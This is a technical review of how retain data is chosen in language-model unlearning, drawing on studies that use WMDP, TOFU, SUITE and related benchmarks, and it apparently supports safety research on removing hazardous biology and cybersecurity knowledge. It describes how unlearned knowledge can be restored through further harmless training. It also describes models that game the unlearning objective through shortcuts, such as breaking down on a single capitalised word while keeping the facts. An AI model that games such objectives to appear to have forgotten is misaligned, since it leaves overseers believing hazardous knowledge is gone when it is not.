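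The subject corpora may not have prevented the losses in virology and computer security. None of the six search terms for the computing corpus concerns security. A passage about databases covers some of what a computer science student learns, but not the facts about malware or encryption that a security course teaches. The biology corpus may have a similar gap. The hazardous topics include viral vector research and methods for reconstructing viruses, so a keyword filter for them probably also removes a lot of harmless virology. The company removing medicine would have the same problem if it filtered its biology papers for anything medical, because it would discard much of the physiology and microbiology that most needs protection.

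### Telling the corpora apart by style

A model can satisfy the training objective without forgetting the right thing, and same-domain text can also help by making this harder. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, a paper mainly about making unlearning harder to reverse. To test their approach on WMDP, they first had to make Gemma-2-2B forget the hazardous material. They had trouble doing so with the original WMDP corpora and with public text such as Wikitext, especially in biology and with methods other than RMU. Those other methods included maximum entropy, which trains a model to spread its predictions evenly over all possible next tokens when it reads forget text.

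They suspected that the forget and retain corpora differed in too many ways besides how hazardous they were. A model could use any of these differences to tell the corpora apart, reach a low training loss, and still answer the test questions.

For example, suppose the company uses medical research papers as the forget set and encyclopedia articles as retain data. Training rewards the model for predicting the papers badly and the articles well. The papers are all about medicine, but they also share a style of dense abbreviations, citations and reports of methods that none of the articles have. A model that predicts badly whenever a text reads like a research paper therefore does as well on both losses as a model that has lost its medical knowledge. Style may even be easier for the model to learn to use, because it shows in almost every sentence, while the medical facts are scattered through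 the text.

The two models differ only on text that training never included:

| Text | Model that lost the subject | Model that reacts to style |
|---|---|---|
| Medical research paper (forget set) | Does badly | Does badly |
| Encyclopedia article about a river (retain data) | Does well | Does well |
| Short exam question about medicine | Does badly | Does well |
| Research paper on how plants grow | Does well | Does badly |

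Lee, Foote and colleagues describe the failure to forget that the exam question shows. They don't discuss the over-forgetting that the plant paper shows, but it follows from the same reasoning. More encyclopedia articles wouldn't help with either problem, because both models do equally well on them. Harmless research papers would help, because a model that reacts to style does badly on them, which raises the retain loss.

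Lee, Foote and colleagues removed the difference in style by rewriting the data. They had Gemini Flash write questions and answers based on passages from the WMDP forget and retain corpora for biology and cybersecurity, and from English Wikipedia. A hazardous biology question and a harmless one now had the same form, so the model had to tell them apart by content. The researchers tried several combinations of data to find the best balance between forgetting and retention. They settled on the forget questions as the forget set, and a retain set of half same-domain questions and half ordinary Wikitext.

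The Wikitext half still looks nothing like the forget questions, so a model can recognise it by style alone. This matters less when the other half consists of harmless questions from the same domain, because a model that does badly on every short question will also do badly on those. The same-domain questions help separate the forget target from similar harmless material, while Wikitext covers a wider range of language and facts.

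The evidence for this explanation is indirect. The researchers offer it as a hypothesis and give no scores for the mixtures they rejected. Rewriting the texts matched the style of the two corpora, but it also made the forget data resemble the WMDP test, which consists of questions. Training a model to fail on short questions about biosecurity could lower its test score even if style had never been a problem.

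Other details fit the hypothesis less well. The trouble was greatest in biology, even though both of WMDP's biology corpora came from PubMed. The cybersecurity corpora should be easier to tell apart by style, because the Mixtral filter selected detailed instructions only for the forget set. Li and colleagues used research papers as the biology forget set and Wikitext as retain data, and brought scores on the WMDP questions close to chance. A model that reacted only to the style of a research paper would still have answered those questions correctly.

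Matching the style of the forget and retain sets also doesn't determine which facts belong in each. Lee, Foote and colleagues give an example of a cybersecurity forget question about how address space layout randomization makes an attack harder. This standard defence shuffles where a program keeps its data in memory, and anyone who protects computers would need to know about it. If the forget set includes questions like this, training in a matched style will remove defensive knowledge more precisely.

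Two experiments with small models in the same paper show that the results of unlearning depend heavily on what distinguishes the forget data from the retain data. In one, the researchers trained a language model on English and Korean, then used maximum entropy to remove Korean, with English as retain data. The model's loss on Korean text more than tripled, while its loss on English rose by only about 1%. The model can distinguish the two languages by their alphabets alone, but that is not a problem here because Korean is what it should lose.

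Researchers trained another model on arithmetic, then made it forget multiplication and division while retaining addition and subtraction. The forget and retain sets contained the same kinds of equations and word problems. Accuracy on multiplication and division fell from 87% to about 1%, but accuracy on addition and subtraction also fell, from 87.5% to 79.5%, even though the retain data covered those operations. After a gentler run, the model solved 86% of addition and subtraction problems but still solved 13% of multiplication and division problems. Closely matched retain data can prevent unlearning from relying on differences in style, but it can't remove the conflict between two skills that use the same weights.

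### Neighbour questions compared with Wikipedia data

*From Anchors to Supervision* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) directly compares nearby and general retain data. Its targets are famous people from RWKU, so the forget sets are much narrower than a whole field. Its method, MAGE, builds training data from the model's own memory by prompting the model about a person many times, recording which names and events keep coming up, and linking them in a graph.

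MAGE then writes questions by following paths through this graph. It writes forget questions from paths that start at the target person, and neighbour questions from paths that avoid the target and start at names closely linked to it. If the target is Taylor Swift, a neighbour question might be about a song on an Ed Sheeran album.

The researchers combined gradient ascent on the forget questions with one of two retain losses, next-word prediction or KL divergence. They tested each combination with the neighbour questions as retain data, then with Wikipedia data instead. The scores below measure word overlap with the correct answers, averaged over eight people. Before unlearning, Llama-2-7B-chat scored 0.6779 on the forget test and 0.6895 on the neighbour test.

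| Retain loss | Retain data | Forget score (lower is better) | Neighbour score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-word prediction | Neighbour questions | 0.4861 | 0.5835 |
| Next-word prediction | Wikipedia | 0.4834 | 0.5644 |
| KL divergence | Neighbour questions | 0.5407 | 0.6157 |
| KL divergence | Wikipedia | 0.5353 | 0.6030 |

Wikipedia data gave a lower neighbour score than neighbour questions with both retain losses. The gap was 0.019 with next-word prediction and 0.013 with KL divergence. The neighbour questions prevented about 15% of the damage that occurred with Wikipedia data. The Wikipedia runs also forgot slightly more, but this accounts for little of the gap. In the runs with neighbour questions, the neighbour score fell by a little over half as much as the forget score. At that rate, the extra forgetting would lower the neighbour score by about 0.001 with next-word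 prediction and 0.003 with KL divergence.

The advantage is modest, and some of it could come from matching the form of the forget questions rather than their subject, as in the work on WMDP. The neighbour questions have the same form as the forget questions, and the paper describes the replacement only as the Wikipedia data that a baseline method used.

Other training choices may also matter more than the retain data. In the same study, gradient ascent without retain data reached a forget score of 0.5366 and a neighbour score of 0.6382, both better than the KL run with neighbour questions. The gradient ascent run used a higher learning rate and more passes through the data, so its better scores don't show that the retain data did harm, but they do show that a difference of one or two hundredths is small compared with what other settings can produce.

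Neighbour questions about a singer's colleagues and rivals also seem to have done little to preserve the model's recall of unrelated facts. With next-word prediction on these questions, the model's MMLU score barely changed, from 0.4240 to 0.4159, but its score on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, fell from 0.4056 to 0.2469. Wikipedia data might have protected that recall better, but the two kinds of data were compared only on the forget and neighbour tests.

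In *On Large Language Model Continual Unlearning*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2024) study a series of unlearning requests to the same model. They motivate their work partly by arguing that when retain data covers only some of what the model originally learned, performance on the rest falls sharply. They also report that existing methods do much worse when retain data is scarce. Their own method uses no retain data, but they gave ample retain data to the methods they compared it with.

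Some of those methods still failed on tasks outside the target. In one experiment, researchers removed requests about work, then travel, then the home from CLINC150, a set of short requests that a model must sort by what the user wants. The table gives accuracy in percent after all three removals for two methods that forgot essentially all the targeted requests. SOGD is a version of gradient difference that also uses the curvature of the loss, and EUL is an unlearning method from 2023.

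| Test | Original model | SOGD | EUL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests to retain | 99.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 |
| Do two sentences mean the same? | 88.0 | 2.9 | 81.3 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 88.7 | 23.7 | 76.3 |

SOGD kept most of its accuracy on the requests it was meant to retain but collapsed on the two unrelated tasks. Both are yes-or-no tasks, so guessing would score around 50%. A score of 2.9% means the model had mostly stopped giving usable answers, which is different from losing the ability to compare sentences. The high retained score suggests that the retain data consisted of similar requests. If so, it preserved performance on that kind of input but not on others. Losses were much smaller with EUL, so the unlearning method also has a large effect.

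Gao and colleagues also see practical difficulties with nearby retain data. Some researchers focus on the knowledge that unlearning is most likely to damage, but that knowledge is hard to identify in advance, and suitable text may be rare or too private to use. General text avoids these problems, which helps explain why it remains so common.

### Retain data in 2026

Li, Zhang and colleagues, describing usual practice in 2026, treat general text such as Wikipedia as the typical retain set and a neighbour set as an addition in some settings. In *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, a November preprint, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) recommend both, and they build their retain set from data close in meaning to the forget set and general text such as Wikitext. The close data for TOFU is about other fictional authors, and for WMDP they suggest harmless academic texts.

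Their reasoning is based on TOFU's tests, which include questions about similar invented authors and about the real world. Coverage is especially important for their method, which restricts the update to directions that barely change the model's internal activations on the retain set. This restriction doesn't guarantee the same for knowledge that the retain set doesn't represent.

The TOFU experiments follow the two-part recipe. When a version of Llama-2-7B had to forget 5% of the authors, the word overlap between its answers and the correct ones fell from 0.97 to 0.48 for those authors and from 0.98 to 0.89 for the retained authors. The description of the WMDP experiment, however, lists only Wikitext as the retain set, with no academic texts.

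The table gives their WMDP results, in percent, for two models of the same families that Li and colleagues used.

| Model and method | WMDP biosecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 64.5 | 60.8 |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 40.9 | 42.4 |
| Zephyr-7B, Wang and colleagues' method | 37.0 | 48.7 |
| Yi-34B-Chat, original | 75.3 | 72.6 |
| Yi-34B-Chat, RMU | 51.2 | 70.6 |
| Yi-34B-Chat, Wang and colleagues' method | 45.2 | 71.0 |

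On Zephyr-7B, the method of Wang, Liu and colleagues lost 12 points on MMLU and RMU lost 18. In the first version of the WMDP paper, CUT lost 1.5 points on the same model and achieved stronger forgetting. Wang, Liu and colleagues describe their MMLU measure as focusing on topics similar to biosecurity and cybersecurity, which could explain some of the difference because Wikitext protects those topics least. But the losses on Yi-34B-Chat were only about two points. The damage therefore varied widely between models and experiments with the same retain corpus, and it isn't possible to tell from these results how much of it harmless academic text would have prevented.

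Researchers seem to choose retain data largely by what is already available. TOFU includes thousands of questions about fictitious authors that the model should still remember, so researchers don't have to build a retain set similar to the forget set. Peleg and colleagues' SUITE provides something similar for narrow real topics. For a whole field, Wikitext is ready to use, whereas building a retain set from the same field means deciding which texts are harmless, removing the hazardous ones without also removing the harmless texts most similar to them, and perhaps rewriting everything in a common form.

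## What makes knowledge close to the forget set: subject, sentence form and shared words

Anyone who builds a retain set from the same field must decide which harmless knowledge is closest to the forget set, whether in subject, sentence form or shared words. Suppose the company removing medicine trains its model to forget the answer to "What is the usual dose of aspirin?" A question about which atoms make up aspirin has a similar subject. "What is the usual depth of a swimming pool?" has nearly the same sentence form but an unrelated subject. A question about the idiom "a dose of your own medicine" shares only some words. Unlearning could damage the model's answers to any of these questions, and the best retain data depends on which answers it damages most.

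### Neighbours by profession, association and sentence form

In *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?*, Chang and Lee (2025) tested the usual assumption among researchers that removing knowledge about people puts questions about similar or related people most at risk. They used three neighbour sets, each made of retain questions that resemble the forget set in one specific way. They removed knowledge of ten real people from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and of two fictional TOFU authors from a version of Llama-2-7B-chat trained on the TOFU data.

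If J. K. Rowling is a target, the domain neighbour set has questions about people in the same profession, such as Mark Twain. The entity neighbour set has questions about people whose Wikipedia pages link to hers and vice versa, such as Emma Watson. The syntactically similar set has questions about unconnected people that have the same sentence form. For "When was J. K. Rowling born?", that could be "When was Nelson Mandela born?"

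To compare sentence forms, Chang and Lee first masked the specifics. GPT-4o replaced the names of people, organisations, works and awards, as well as dates, with a placeholder. A question about the year Michael Crichton graduated from Harvard Medical School became "What year did {X} graduate from {X}?" They then computed the Levenshtein distance $d$ between two masked questions, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions of characters that turns one into the other. Dividing by the length of the longer question gives a similarity score:

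$$\mathrm{sim}(s_1, s_2) = 1 - \frac{d(s_1', s_2')}{\max(|s_1'|,\, |s_2'|)}$$

Here $s_1'$ and $s_2'$ are the masked questions and the bars denote length. Identical questions score 1. Chang and Lee count two questions as similar in form if they score 0.75 or above and as different if they score 0.4 or below.

"When was {X} born?" and "Where was {X} born?" are two edits apart, and the longer question has 19 characters, so they score 1 − 2/19, or 0.89. "When was {X} born?" and "When did {X} die?" have almost the same grammar, but they are seven edits apart and score 0.61, which counts as neither similar nor different. The score is only a rough guide to grammar, and it also depends on length, since a short question can never score high against a long one.

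Chang and Lee grouped the forget questions into clusters of at least three with similar forms, and filled the masked templates with names from outside the other sets. They kept only questions that the model could answer before unlearning. For the real people, this left 150 forget questions, 150 domain neighbours, 182 entity neighbours and 212 syntactic neighbours. They also limited the similarity in form between the forget questions and every domain and entity neighbour to 0.4, so the comparison separates similarity of subject from similarity of form.

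### Which neighbours lost most

Chang and Lee used four forget losses: gradient ascent, NPO, and two that teach the model to refuse. IDK trains it to reply that it doesn't know, and direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it to prefer such a reply to its original answer. A run that forgets more usually does more damage, so they tuned every run to a similar level of forgetting, between 0.65 and 0.75 on a scale where the original model scored 0.30. Their utility score averages four measures, including the answer's word overlap with the correct answer and the probability the model gives the correct answer.

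The table gives the percentage of utility that each neighbour set lost in the experiment with real people, before the researchers added any retain data.

| Method | Same profession | Associated people | Same sentence form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 43 | 42 | 51 |
| NPO | 43 | 43 | 52 |
| IDK | 74 | 72 | 77 |
| DPO | 70 | 76 | 82 |

Questions with the same sentence form as the forget set lost most under all four methods. Chang and Lee found that questions sharing both its form and its subject lost even more.

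The result for TOFU is less clear. Chang and Lee write that the same-form questions lost more there too, but the scores in their appendix show the opposite. After gradient ascent, for instance, scores fell by 42% for the domain neighbours and 35% for the same-form questions. Swapped column labels would explain the conflict. Each TOFU set also has only 34 questions, so the experiment with real people is the better evidence.

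Chang and Lee also found that unlearning did less damage to same-form questions about people than to same-form questions about other things, even though all the targets were people. After gradient ascent, utility fell by 51% on questions about people and by 84% on those about companies. The exact size of the difference is doubtful because their table lists identical scores for gradient ascent and NPO in all four non-human categories, which looks like a copying error.

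Sentence form may not be the whole cause, however, because questions with the same form usually ask for the same kind of fact. Every question of the form "When was X born?" asks for a birth date. When Chang and Lee had GPT-4o reword the test questions, the set that originally shared the form still lost more after gradient ascent, 56% against 49%. That would make sense if the model had become worse at recalling birth dates, however the question is worded. But the two sets ended with almost equal scores, 0.310 and 0.313, and the percentages differed because the same-form set had started higher.

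They also measured gradients during unlearning and found that their length grew faster on same-form questions. Damage also depends on the gradients' direction, as the inner product in the first-order formula shows. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports that gradients on same-form text align closely with gradients on the forgotten text. In the main experiment, the researchers made a model forget ten TOFU authors, then trained it further on harmless questions to see whether the authors' full names came back. Training on questions about the same authors' birthplaces and jobs restored little, even though the answers could contain those names. Training on questions that asked for other authors' full names restored much more. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, it brought forgotten names back within a few updates, while training on the questions about the same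 authors brought back none.

A retain step is much like a step of that further training, so retain questions in the same form as the forget questions could undo some of the forgetting while they protect other knowledge. Nearby retain data had the same drawback in the three-weight example. Yoon and colleagues suggest rewording the forget questions in many forms before unlearning, and report that this makes the forgotten facts harder to restore and eases the tradeoff between forgetting and utility.

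### Training on each kind of neighbour

Chang and Lee then used each neighbour set in turn as retain data and tested the model on all three. They repeated this with the four forget losses and with two retain losses, next-word prediction and KL divergence. The table gives the percentage of utility lost (lower is better), averaged over the four forget losses.

| Retain loss | Retain data | Test: same profession | Test: associated people | Test: same sentence form |
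|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 57.4 | 58.3 | 65.8 |
| Next-word prediction | Same profession | 55.1 | 57.3 | 61.9 |
| Next-word prediction | Associated people | 50.1 | 50.2 | 61.0 |
| Next-word prediction | Same sentence form | 50.2 | 53.7 | 46.8 |
| KL divergence | Same profession | 62.1 | 59.4 | 63.9 |
| KL divergence | Associated people | 62.0 | 59.6 | 67.4 |
| KL divergence | Same sentence form | 53.7 | 53.8 | 58.3 |

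Same-form retain data protected same-form questions best. Chang and Lee report an average advantage over the other two kinds of retain data of 14.7 percentage points with next-word prediction and 7.35 with KL divergence. With KL divergence, same-form data was best on all three tests, and with next-word prediction it was clearly behind only on associated people, by 3.5 points.

Questions about people in the same profession helped surprisingly little as retain data, even for other questions about that profession. With next-word prediction, they reduced the loss on that test by about two points, but with KL divergence, the loss was greater than with no retain data. Forgetting was only roughly equal across runs, so gaps of a few points mean little. Still, this result doesn't support the idea that a shared profession is enough to make good retain data.

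The averages also hide large differences between methods. With gradient ascent and next-word prediction, utility on same-form questions was 0.535 after training on same-form data and 0.239 after training on same-profession data. With NPO, the scores were 0.374 and 0.409, so same-form data did not give the large benefit it gave with gradient ascent. The NPO run with same-form data had forgotten somewhat more, which could explain its slightly lower score.

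### SUITE and the Challenger disaster

Peleg and colleagues built SUITE to measure closeness in more detail. Its four forget topics are the 1986 Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's medical history and Britney Spears's conservatorship. For the first topic, unlearning should remove the model's knowledge of the disaster but keep its knowledge of the space shuttle's earlier flights.

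The researchers ask about each forget fact in three ways. A direct question names the topic, as in "How many seconds after liftoff did the Challenger break apart?" A reverse question gives the fact and asks for the topic. An indirect question, which appears only in the test, refers to the topic through clues such as a disaster in January 1986. The researchers word each question in several ways and count a fact as forgotten only if no wording gets the model to reveal it.

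Some of the 16 retain tiers for the Challenger disaster, from the nearest subject to the most distant, are:

| Tier | Subject | Use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The shuttle Challenger, apart from the disaster | Training and test |
| 1 | The Columbia shuttle disaster | Training and test |
| 3 | The Chernobyl nuclear disaster | Training and test |
| 4 | The Apollo 13 mission | Training and test |
| 10 | The collapse of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge | Training and test |
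| 11 | The Deepwater Horizon oil spill | Test only |
| 14 | The Apollo 11 mission | Test only |
| 15 | The International Space Station | Test only |

Gemini-3-Pro produced the order, with human checks, and parts of it are debatable. For example, a moon landing could easily be closer to a shuttle disaster than a bridge collapse is. The middle of the scale is therefore approximate, but tier 0 is clearly the nearest. Peleg and colleagues acknowledge that someone unlearning a single model could use that model to find its nearest topics.

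SUITE also has three other kinds of retain question. Syntactic questions keep the form of a forget question but change the subject, as in "How many seconds after the starting gun did Usain Bolt finish the 100m?" Lexical questions reuse words from the topic in another sense, as in a question about the depth of the ocean trench Challenger Deep. General questions cover unrelated facts, such as the year of Julius Caesar's assassination.

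### Good scores on the training questions

To see what these extra questions add, Peleg and colleagues made a simpler dataset, LKF\*, from part of SUITE. It follows the design of LKF, an earlier dataset about lesser-known historical facts. The forget questions in LKF\* are all direct, and its retain data has 125 questions from tiers 1 to 5, with rewordings. As in LKF, the retain test uses new wordings of the training questions.

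They unlearned the Challenger disaster from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with six methods. Three, GradDiff (gradient difference), NPO and PDU, train the model to give the correct answers to the retain questions. PDU adjusts the balance between forgetting and retention by treating them as a constrained optimization problem. The other three, RMU, JensUn and JensUn++, train the model to stay close to its original behaviour on the retain data. JensUn and its successor JensUn++ also train it to refuse the forget questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the LKF\* test and on new questions about the same five subjects.

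| Method | Training questions in new wordings | New questions from tiers 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 27.7 | 36.0 |
| GradDiff | 44.9 | 13.6 |
| NPO | 76.5 | 20.8 |
| PDU | 46.4 | 24.0 |
| RMU | 26.1 | 37.6 |
| JensUn | 26.9 | 36.0 |
| JensUn++ | 24.1 | 32.0 |

NPO appears to have nearly tripled the model's knowledge when it is tested on the training questions, but the model lost over 40% of its original score on new questions about the same subjects. The retain loss had taught it answers it didn't know before, while unlearning damaged its other knowledge of those subjects. The same happened with GradDiff and PDU. The three methods that match the original model show no such gain on the training questions.

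The problem was much worse at a higher learning rate. In one NPO run, the model answered 92.0% of the reworded training questions correctly, but its MMLU score fell from 58.0% to 32.8%, not far above guessing. A researcher who checked only the training questions would have chosen this run as the best NPO run, although it was the worst.

The same risk applies to WMDP whenever a paper names MMLU as its retain set. The researchers may have only tested on MMLU, as Li and colleagues did after training on Wikitext. If they also trained on MMLU questions, a high score on those questions could come from new learning, as NPO's did.

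### Subject, form and words compared

The models trained on LKF\* also let us compare kinds of closeness, because their retain data included nothing about the shuttle itself, no same-form questions and no questions that reuse words from the topic. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on SUITE's test questions.

| Method | The shuttle itself (tier 0) | Tiers 6 to 15 | Same sentence form | Shared words | General |
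|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 44.0 | 47.6 | 36.0 | 70.0 | 86.0 |
| GradDiff | 0.0 | 18.8 | 6.0 | 42.0 | 64.0 |
| NPO | 16.0 | 38.0 | 26.0 | 58.0 | 85.0 |
| PDU | 12.0 | 34.0 | 20.0 | 64.0 | 87.0 |
| RMU | 0.0 | 44.8 | 34.0 | 56.0 | 84.0 |
| JensUn | 0.0 | 43.2 | 24.0 | 64.0 | 88.0 |
| JensUn++ | 0.0 | 43.2 | 36.0 | 70.0 | 87.0 |

With every method, the model lost most on the shuttle itself, and four methods wiped out its score on that tier. The same-form questions came next in most cases. With GradDiff, NPO, PDU and JensUn, the model lost a larger share of its original score on them than on the questions from tiers 6 to 15.

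This is compatible with Chang and Lee's conclusion that sentence form may matter more than subject, because they removed everything about a person and so had no harmless facts about that person left to test. Their nearest neighbours by subject were other writers or associates of the target, which are more like the Columbia disaster than the first flight of the Challenger, and they deliberately gave those neighbours different sentence forms. Their study shows that a shared form can matter more than a loosely related subject. In the SUITE results, harmless facts about the very thing the model should partly forget are at greater risk than facts that share only the sentence form or a loosely related subject.

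Tier 0 questions also tend to contain the word "Challenger", so a reaction to the word could explain their losses, and for RMU it probably does. Peleg and colleagues asked the RMU model ten harmless questions containing the word, including which American carmaker makes a muscle car called the Challenger. The model produced gibberish for all ten. When they wrote "challenger" without the capital, the model gave readable answers and correctly named Dodge.

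The capitalised word appeared only in the forget questions of LKF\*, and the model had apparently learned to break down whenever a prompt contained it. This shortcut is similar to telling corpora apart by style, and it also explains why RMU failed to forget the facts. The model revealed only 4% of them when asked direct questions, which name the Challenger, but all of them when asked reverse questions, which don't.

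The JensUn++ model learned to refuse questions about the shuttle as a subject, because nothing in its retain data showed where the forget topic ended. It refused to say what year the shuttle first flew. The shared word can't explain this refusal, since the model answered all ten harmless questions fluently and kept its score on the shared-word test.

Shared words matter because people often mention a forgotten field in harmless requests. Forget-adjacent utility is accuracy on harmless questions whose prompts contain material close to the forgotten domain. Better use of the same retain data can improve it.

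### Training on the full SUITE data

Peleg and colleagues then used the same methods to train on the full SUITE data, including tier 0 and the syntactic, lexical and general questions. The table compares the results with those from LKF\*. "Still known" is the percentage of forget facts that at least one question could still elicit from the model, and "retain" is the average score on SUITE's retain questions. The original model scored 100 on "still known" and 51.1 on "retain".

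| Method | LKF\*: still known | LKF\*: retain | SUITE: still known | SUITE: retain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 16.0 | 23.8 | 4.0 | 45.2 |
| NPO | 96.0 | 40.8 | 12.0 | 39.8 |
| PDU | 92.0 | 39.5 | 36.0 | 46.8 |
| RMU | 100.0 | 46.9 | 100.0 | 49.8 |
| JensUn | 12.0 | 45.7 | 0.0 | 49.1 |
| JensUn++ | 4.0 | 47.1 | 0.0 | 50.5 |

GradDiff's retain score nearly doubled, and it forgot more. NPO's retain score fell by one point, but it forgot far more than after training on LKF\*, when it had forgotten hardly anything. RMU retained slightly more but still failed to forget.

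The retain data accounts for only part of the improvement. SUITE also adds reverse questions to the forget set, which helps explain the better forgetting. GradDiff used a learning rate ten times lower on SUITE than on LKF\*, and a lower rate usually does less damage. The JensUn result is cleaner evidence about retention, because its retain score rose by 3.4 points on SUITE even though its learning rate was higher there than on LKF\*.

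The clearest gain is in tier 0. JensUn++ answered none of the test questions about the shuttle after training on LKF\*, but 36% after training on SUITE. The original model answered 44%. Tier 0 has only 25 test questions, so the remaining gap is two questions.

The table gives further evidence, with scores for JensUn++ on three models when the researchers removed the four topics one after another and when they removed all four at once. The witch trials have no tier 0, so the 75 tier 0 questions come from the other three topics.

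| Model | Original | One after another | All at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.0 | 38.7 | 36.0 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 38.7 | 29.3 | 22.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 40.0 | 37.3 | 33.3 |

Every model lost more of tier 0 when the four topics were removed together. Ministral lost 16 points on tier 0, although its average over all retain questions fell by only 1.8 points in the same run. This effect may be specific to JensUn++, since JensUn kept more of tier 0 on Llama when it removed the four topics together.

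Peleg and colleagues also left out one kind of retain question at a time when using JensUn++ to unlearn the Challenger disaster. Leaving out the same-form questions lowered the overall retain score from 50.5 to 48.5, the largest drop among the three kinds they tested. Most of the loss was in tiers 1 to 10, which fits Chang and Lee's finding that same-form retain data also protects other kinds of knowledge. Leaving out the general questions lowered the overall score to 50.0.

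Without the lexical questions it was 49.5, but the score on the lexical test rose from 62 to 68. The tier 0 questions already include the word "Challenger" in a harmless setting, which may make separate questions for it unnecessary. These differences are small and come from single runs. The researchers also didn't try leaving out the 16-tier subject questions, so we can't tell whether subject or form matters more.

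### From one topic to a whole field

Both studies remove knowledge of a few people or topics. Chang and Lee say they didn't test removing hazardous knowledge, and the largest SUITE run covers only 100 facts. The results of both studies may only partly carry over to a field such as medicine.

Sentence form is easiest to define when the forget set is a list of short questions. When it covers a whole field, it often consists of documents, and the equivalent of sentence form is writing style. Subject can clearly matter at that scale even when the form differs. On WMDP, unlearning a forget set of research papers lowered the virology score to chance, although the multiple-choice test questions look nothing like those papers. If the company turns its medical texts into questions, the evidence supports writing harmless questions in the same forms and including some about the same drugs, organs and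 microbes.

The second part of that advice requires much more retain data when the forget set covers a whole field. The Challenger disaster has one tier 0, about one shuttle, while medicine has something like a tier 0 for every substance and body part it deals with, such as the chemistry of aspirin or the physics of how a heart pumps. For each SUITE topic, the researchers used between 425 and 450 retain questions, before rewording, to mark the boundary around 25 facts.

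## How much retain data is needed, and how to choose the examples

At SUITE's rate of 17 or 18 retain questions for each forget fact, a company that wanted to remove 10,000 medical facts would need at least 170,000 retain questions. The number needed may be much lower, because many medical facts have the same neighbours. For example, the chemistry of aspirin is closely related to hundreds of facts about treatment, but the retain data needs to cover it only once.

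The number of examples in a retain set is its volume, which is different from its coverage. A thousand passages about rivers have plenty of volume but don't cover enzymes. The two are connected when the company draws passages at random. If a share $p$ of the passages in a corpus deals with enzymes, the chance that a sample of $n$ passages includes at least one of them is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If one Wikipedia passage in a thousand is about enzymes, a sample of 25 passages has a 2% chance of including one, and a sample of 500 has a 39% chance. The company would need about 3,000 passages for a 95% chance. If it drew from a biology corpus where one passage in 50 is about enzymes, about 150 would be enough. Adding more passages is therefore an inefficient way to cover rare subjects, and a single passage would probably do little to protect them anyway.

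### Cutting 500 passages to 25

Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of retain data in *RA²*. Their unlearning method, also called RA², moves the model's activations on forget text towards those it produces on retain text. They used it to remove WMDP's biology and cybersecurity knowledge from Zephyr-7B, first with 500 Wikitext examples as retain data, then with 250, 100, 50 and 25 of those examples.

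Every run trained on the same total number of retain examples, counting repeats, so the run with the smallest retain set repeated each example 20 times as often as the run with the largest. The runs differed only in the variety of the retain text.

The table gives percent accuracy on MMLU and on three tests of forget-adjacent utility. These tests also use MMLU questions, but they insert hazard-related content into the question, put a WMDP question before it, or label the context as a biosecurity risk.

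| Retain examples | MMLU | Inserted content | After a WMDP question | Biosecurity label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.1 | 61.1 | 55.9 | 53.1 |
| 500 | 56.56 | 56.67 | 41.77 | 56.25 |
| 250 | 52.85 | 53.21 | 44.19 | 48.44 |
| 100 | 55.90 | 58.28 | 52.04 | 53.12 |
| 50 | 54.90 | 57.41 | 50.11 | 50.00 |
| 25 | 56.03 | 58.11 | 51.82 | 48.44 |

MMLU did not decline steadily as the number of retain examples fell. The lowest score came with 250 examples, and the score with 25 was only half a point below that with 500. The dip at 250 is too large to be ordinary variation between runs, because ten runs of the main experiment with different random seeds had an MMLU standard deviation of only 0.06 points. The particular examples in a subset may therefore matter more than their number.

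When Ling and colleagues cut the retain set to 100 examples or fewer, the scores after a WMDP question rose by about ten points. They don't report how much these runs forgot, so this result doesn't show that less retain data protects a model better. The runs may also have forgotten less. In a separate experiment with RA², the researchers reduced the strength of the forgetting by a third, and the score after a WMDP question rose from 44.6% to 53.9%. But the average WMDP score also rose, from 30.6% to 49.7%, so the model had kept much of the hazardous knowledge.

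The scores labeled biosecurity fell from 56.25% to 48.44%, which is probably a drop of only five questions. All the scores in that column are close to multiples of 1/64, so the test probably has 64 questions.

Twenty-five passages could be enough to protect general skills here, for three reasons. First, RA² updates just one weight matrix in each of four layers, so most of the model doesn't change. Second, its retain loss compares activations for every token. In the main runs, the first 32 or so passages supplied over 5,000 token activations, or about 160 each, so 25 passages would provide roughly 4,000 to compare. Third, repeating a passage doesn't lead the model to memorise it, whereas with next-word prediction it could.

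We can learn very little about same-domain coverage from the experiment, because every subset is general text. If none of the 500 passages were about viruses, removing 475 of them couldn't have reduced the coverage of virology. A test of coverage would keep the number of passages at 500, replace some of them with harmless microbiology, and report the virology score separately.

### Repairing a damaged model

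Repairing a model takes far more data when the damage affects the whole network. Lee, Foote and colleagues cause such damage deliberately in their method UNDO, because a short round of training on forget text can otherwise restore what a model seemed to have lost. They first unlearn the target in the usual way. They then copy the unlearned model, damage all the copy's weights, and repair it by distillation, which means training it to match the unlearned model's output probabilities. The copy is meant to regain the unlearned model's behaviour without the knowledge hidden in that model's weights.

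If $\theta_u$ stands for the weights of the unlearned model and $N$ for random numbers of the kind used to initialise a new network, the damaged weights are

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_u + \alpha\beta N$$

The noise level $\alpha$ sets how far the copy moves from the unlearned model, and $\beta$ scales the random noise. For Gemma-2-2B, the researchers set $\beta$ to zero, so they only shrank the weights. At $\alpha = 0.25$, for example, every weight shrinks to 75% of its value.

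They used the retain questions they wrote from WMDP's corpora during the unlearning stage. For the repair, they used 300 million tokens of much more general data: 35% educational web pages, 35% Wikipedia articles, 29% instructions and answers generated by other language models, and 1% questions and answers about Wikipedia. That is 0.015% of the 2 trillion tokens Gemma-2-2B was originally trained on. One repair run took about seven hours on a single H200, a high-end GPU.

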